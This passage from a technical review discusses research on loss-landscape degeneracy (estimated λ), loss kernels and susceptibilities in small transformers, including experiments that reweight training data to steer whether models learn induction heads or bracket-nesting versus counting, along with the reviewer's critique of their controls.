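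At the end of training, components with higher estimated λ tended to have larger causal effects, meaning that removing them changed the predictions more (rank correlation 0.64). On natural text containing brackets, the correlation fell to 0.16, although the researchers had not identified a circuit for that case.

They also measured curvature at all 154 training checkpoints. Changes in a component's total curvature had a correlation of 0.51 with changes in its causal effect, after correcting for overall loss, weight size and training time. But the correlation was 0.50 when they replaced the component's effect with the median effect across the model, and 0.26 when they replaced it with the effect of another component chosen at random. Most of the agreement therefore reflects a trend shared by the whole model.

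A component's curvature also depends heavily on the rest of the network, even when the measurement is restricted to one head. Ji and colleagues attribute only about 21% of the changes in this curvature to the component's own weights, and the remainder to weights before and after it.

A narrower measure, the curvature of the loss when only a component's output is scaled, had a correlation of 0.97 with causal effects. This is less surprising, because removing a component means scaling its output to zero.

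Ji and colleagues also give reasons to doubt the sampler. Under standard settings, the sampling runs moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. Pulling the weights back toward their original values strongly enough to prevent this made the samples depend almost entirely on the pull rather than on the loss. They therefore used only settings that preserve the predictions. In the region sampled under those settings, the loss was almost perfectly quadratic, and at one representative setting higher-order terms changed the estimate by about 0.03%.

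The estimate of λ in this region mostly counts directions whose curvature exceeds a threshold set by the sampler's settings, although λ is supposed to measure more than curvature. The curvatures have no clear gap between large and small, so the count keeps changing as the threshold changes. It grew about sixteenfold when one combined setting increased a hundredfold.

Wang and colleagues concede that they can't guarantee that their values for transformers are accurate, but they expect the ranking of attention heads to be correct. A correct ranking is enough to compare heads under the same settings, though it wouldn't show that the ranking reflects degeneracy rather than curvature.

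### Which inputs depend on the same weights?

Two related methods use the same sampled settings to study how a network handles particular inputs.

The loss kernel of Adam and colleagues measures whether the losses on two inputs rise and fall together as the weights vary around a trained solution. Suppose some weights affect only addition and others only division. Varying the first group changes the losses on many sums together but doesn't affect the losses on divisions, so the covariance between the two tasks' losses is zero.

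Adam and colleagues tested this on a small transformer trained on both operations modulo 97. Covariances were close to zero between the tasks and much larger within each task, and a map based on the kernel separated the two tasks. However, they gave each operation its own input symbols, so some of the weights were separate by design. They also did not establish whether the network used separate mechanisms for the two operations.

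They then applied the kernel to an image classifier, using 10,000 photographs. The photographs formed groups such as dogs, birds and musical instruments, which broadly matched WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. During training, broad groups appeared before narrower ones. This is evidence that the kernel finds meaningful similarities, but neither experiment used a language model.

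Susceptibilities, which Baker and colleagues introduced for language models in 2025, measure how a network would respond to a small change in its training data. For a component C and an example x, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓₓ − L),

where φ is the rise in average loss when only C varies, ℓₓ is the loss on the example and L is the average loss. The covariance is taken over the sampled settings, so no retraining is needed.

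For example, suppose a model has one weight, w, and an average loss of w². We sample w with probability proportional to exp(−100w² − 250w²), where the second term pulls the samples towards the solution. The average of w² over the samples is 1/700, or about 0.00143. If an example with loss 9w² is then given 10% of the data's weight, the average loss becomes 1.8w². The samples move closer to zero and the average of w² falls to about 0.00116, so the susceptibility is negative.

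### Choosing data to change what a network learns

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use this relationship in reverse. They collect the susceptibilities of many components to many examples in a matrix χ. If dh is a small change in the weights given to the examples, the components' response is

dμ = χ dh.

The smallest change in the data that produces a desired response dμ is dh = χ⁺dμ, where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the matrix χ.

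Their first experiment used Hoogland and colleagues' small language model. One of the main patterns in its susceptibility matrix linked repeated text to the induction circuit. The researchers scored each training token by this pattern, then trained new models in which the highest-scoring tokens counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual, with four models at each weight.

At weight zero, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. At weights two and four, they formed earlier and became stronger. Models with normal weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those at weight four often had three. The tests for induction heads used attention patterns, so they did not depend on the susceptibilities.

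The models with unchanged weights went through the same training procedure, so they control for other features of that procedure, such as repeated use of a smaller dataset. But Wang and Murfet report no control with randomly chosen tokens, or with repeated phrases found by a simple text search. If training doesn't reward a network for predicting repeated text, we would expect it not to learn to do so, whatever the landscape looks like. The experiment shows that susceptibilities can identify the relevant tokens, but calculating them took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

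The second experiment is a stronger test because the added data didn't directly reward either algorithm. It used the bracket task of Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, in which counting the brackets and checking their nesting give different answers only on test sequences such as "))((".

Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities for 1,024 training sequences. They compared the three models that most clearly checked nesting with the three that most clearly counted, and looked for sequences with very different susceptibilities in the two groups. Two types stood out:

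- **Almost nested:** a properly nested sequence followed by two extra closing brackets, such as "(()())))".
- **Almost equal:** a sequence with two more of one bracket than of the other, in which closing brackets tend to run ahead of opening ones, such as "))(())".

Both rules reject both types of sequence. The researchers generated many more sequences of each type, used them to replace other rejected sequences, and trained 100 new models on each dataset. They also estimated λ on the new data for 15 of the original models.

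| Training data | Test sequences classified by nesting | Effect on estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% | – |
| More almost nested | 0.4% | Rose in nesting models, hardly changed in counting models |
| More almost equal | 49.7% | Fell in all models, most in nesting models |

All 100 models learned to count when the dataset had more almost-nested sequences, and nesting became more common when it had more almost-equal sequences. The two datasets partly control for each other, because both replaced many of the original sequences but had opposite effects. Wang and Murfet did not report a dataset whose added sequences were chosen at random or by a simpler measure such as the loss.

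The researchers also used their own judgment, along with the formula, to select the data. They set aside some properly nested sequences with equally extreme susceptibilities because these were harder to interpret, then wrote rules to generate the others. The method needed trained examples of both algorithms before it could favor one.

### Did λ produce the change?

Wang and Murfet's explanation is that SGD shares the Bayesian preference for lower λ. The first dataset changed the estimates as they intended. The second was meant to raise λ for counting but lowered it for both algorithms. The gap in λ still moved in favor of nesting, so the behavior changed as predicted, though not for the predicted reason. They suggest that the change in the data was too large for a formula that assumes small changes.

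A second possible reason is that the susceptibility describes how the samples move while φ, the loss being averaged, stays fixed, whereas a new estimate of λ also uses the new loss. In the one-weight example, the susceptibility was negative because the average of w² fell. But the estimate of λ rose from 0.14 to about 0.21 (100 × 1.8 × 0.00116) on the new data, even though the change in the data was modest.

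Moreover, the true λ is ½ in both cases. More generally, if a solution fits every example exactly, changing how common each type of example is multiplies the nearby loss by a factor between two positive constants. This changes the width of the low-loss region but not the exponent λ, as long as no type of example disappears or appears for the first time. The original data already contained the types of bracket sequences that were added, so in the idealized case of zero loss, a change in λ can't explain the result. A change in the size of the low-loss regions still could, and real networks never reach exactly zero loss.

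A more ordinary explanation is that the new data made one rule easier to learn than the other. In an almost-nested sequence, the nesting goes wrong only at the very end, so a network that checks nesting has little evidence of the error. Almost-equal sequences often go wrong early and stay wrong for longer, which may make the error easier to detect. Both types have counts that differ by two, so the difficulty of counting alone can't explain why they had opposite effects. This explanation is untested, but it would fit the behavioral results without relying on λ.

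Susceptibilities have also guided training outside language. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, trained a transformer with 15 million parameters to generate grids in which occupied squares form a connected path from bottom to top. Susceptibilities suggested that training on grids with fewer occupied squares would make this task easier to learn. New models learned it faster when trained mostly on sparse grids and more slowly when trained mostly on dense ones. The researchers measured learning by how far the largest connected cluster reached in the generated grids, a test independent of the loss landscape's geometry. This shows that susceptibilities can predict which training data will help, but the result concerns how fast models learn rather than which algorithm they learn.

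### Does geometry only restate the effects of data and architecture?

The architecture, the data and the penalty for errors determine the loss landscape. One could therefore argue that repeated text causes induction heads to form, and that λ changes only as a side effect. Patterning can't rule this out, because it changes the data, which affects other parts of training as well as the landscape.

Susceptibilities do follow the data closely. In another experiment, Wang and Murfet replaced long runs of spaces in the training text with single spaces, and a distinct group of space tokens in their susceptibility map lost its shape. When they added long runs of closing braces instead, a similar group of brace tokens appeared. They chose both changes by looking at the map, without using the patterning formula.

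The geometry can still be a useful explanation even if the data determine it. The motion of molecules determines the temperature of a gas, but we can use temperature to predict which way heat will flow without following every molecule. Degeneracy could be useful in a similar way if changes to the data that had the same effect on λ also had the same effect on learning, but none of these studies tests whether they do.

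A more direct test would change the landscape while keeping the data and the functions the model can represent fixed, as in the factored identity network. A comparable experiment on the bracket task would change the relative λ of counting and nesting, without changing the training sequences, to see whether the proportion of models that learn each rule also changes.
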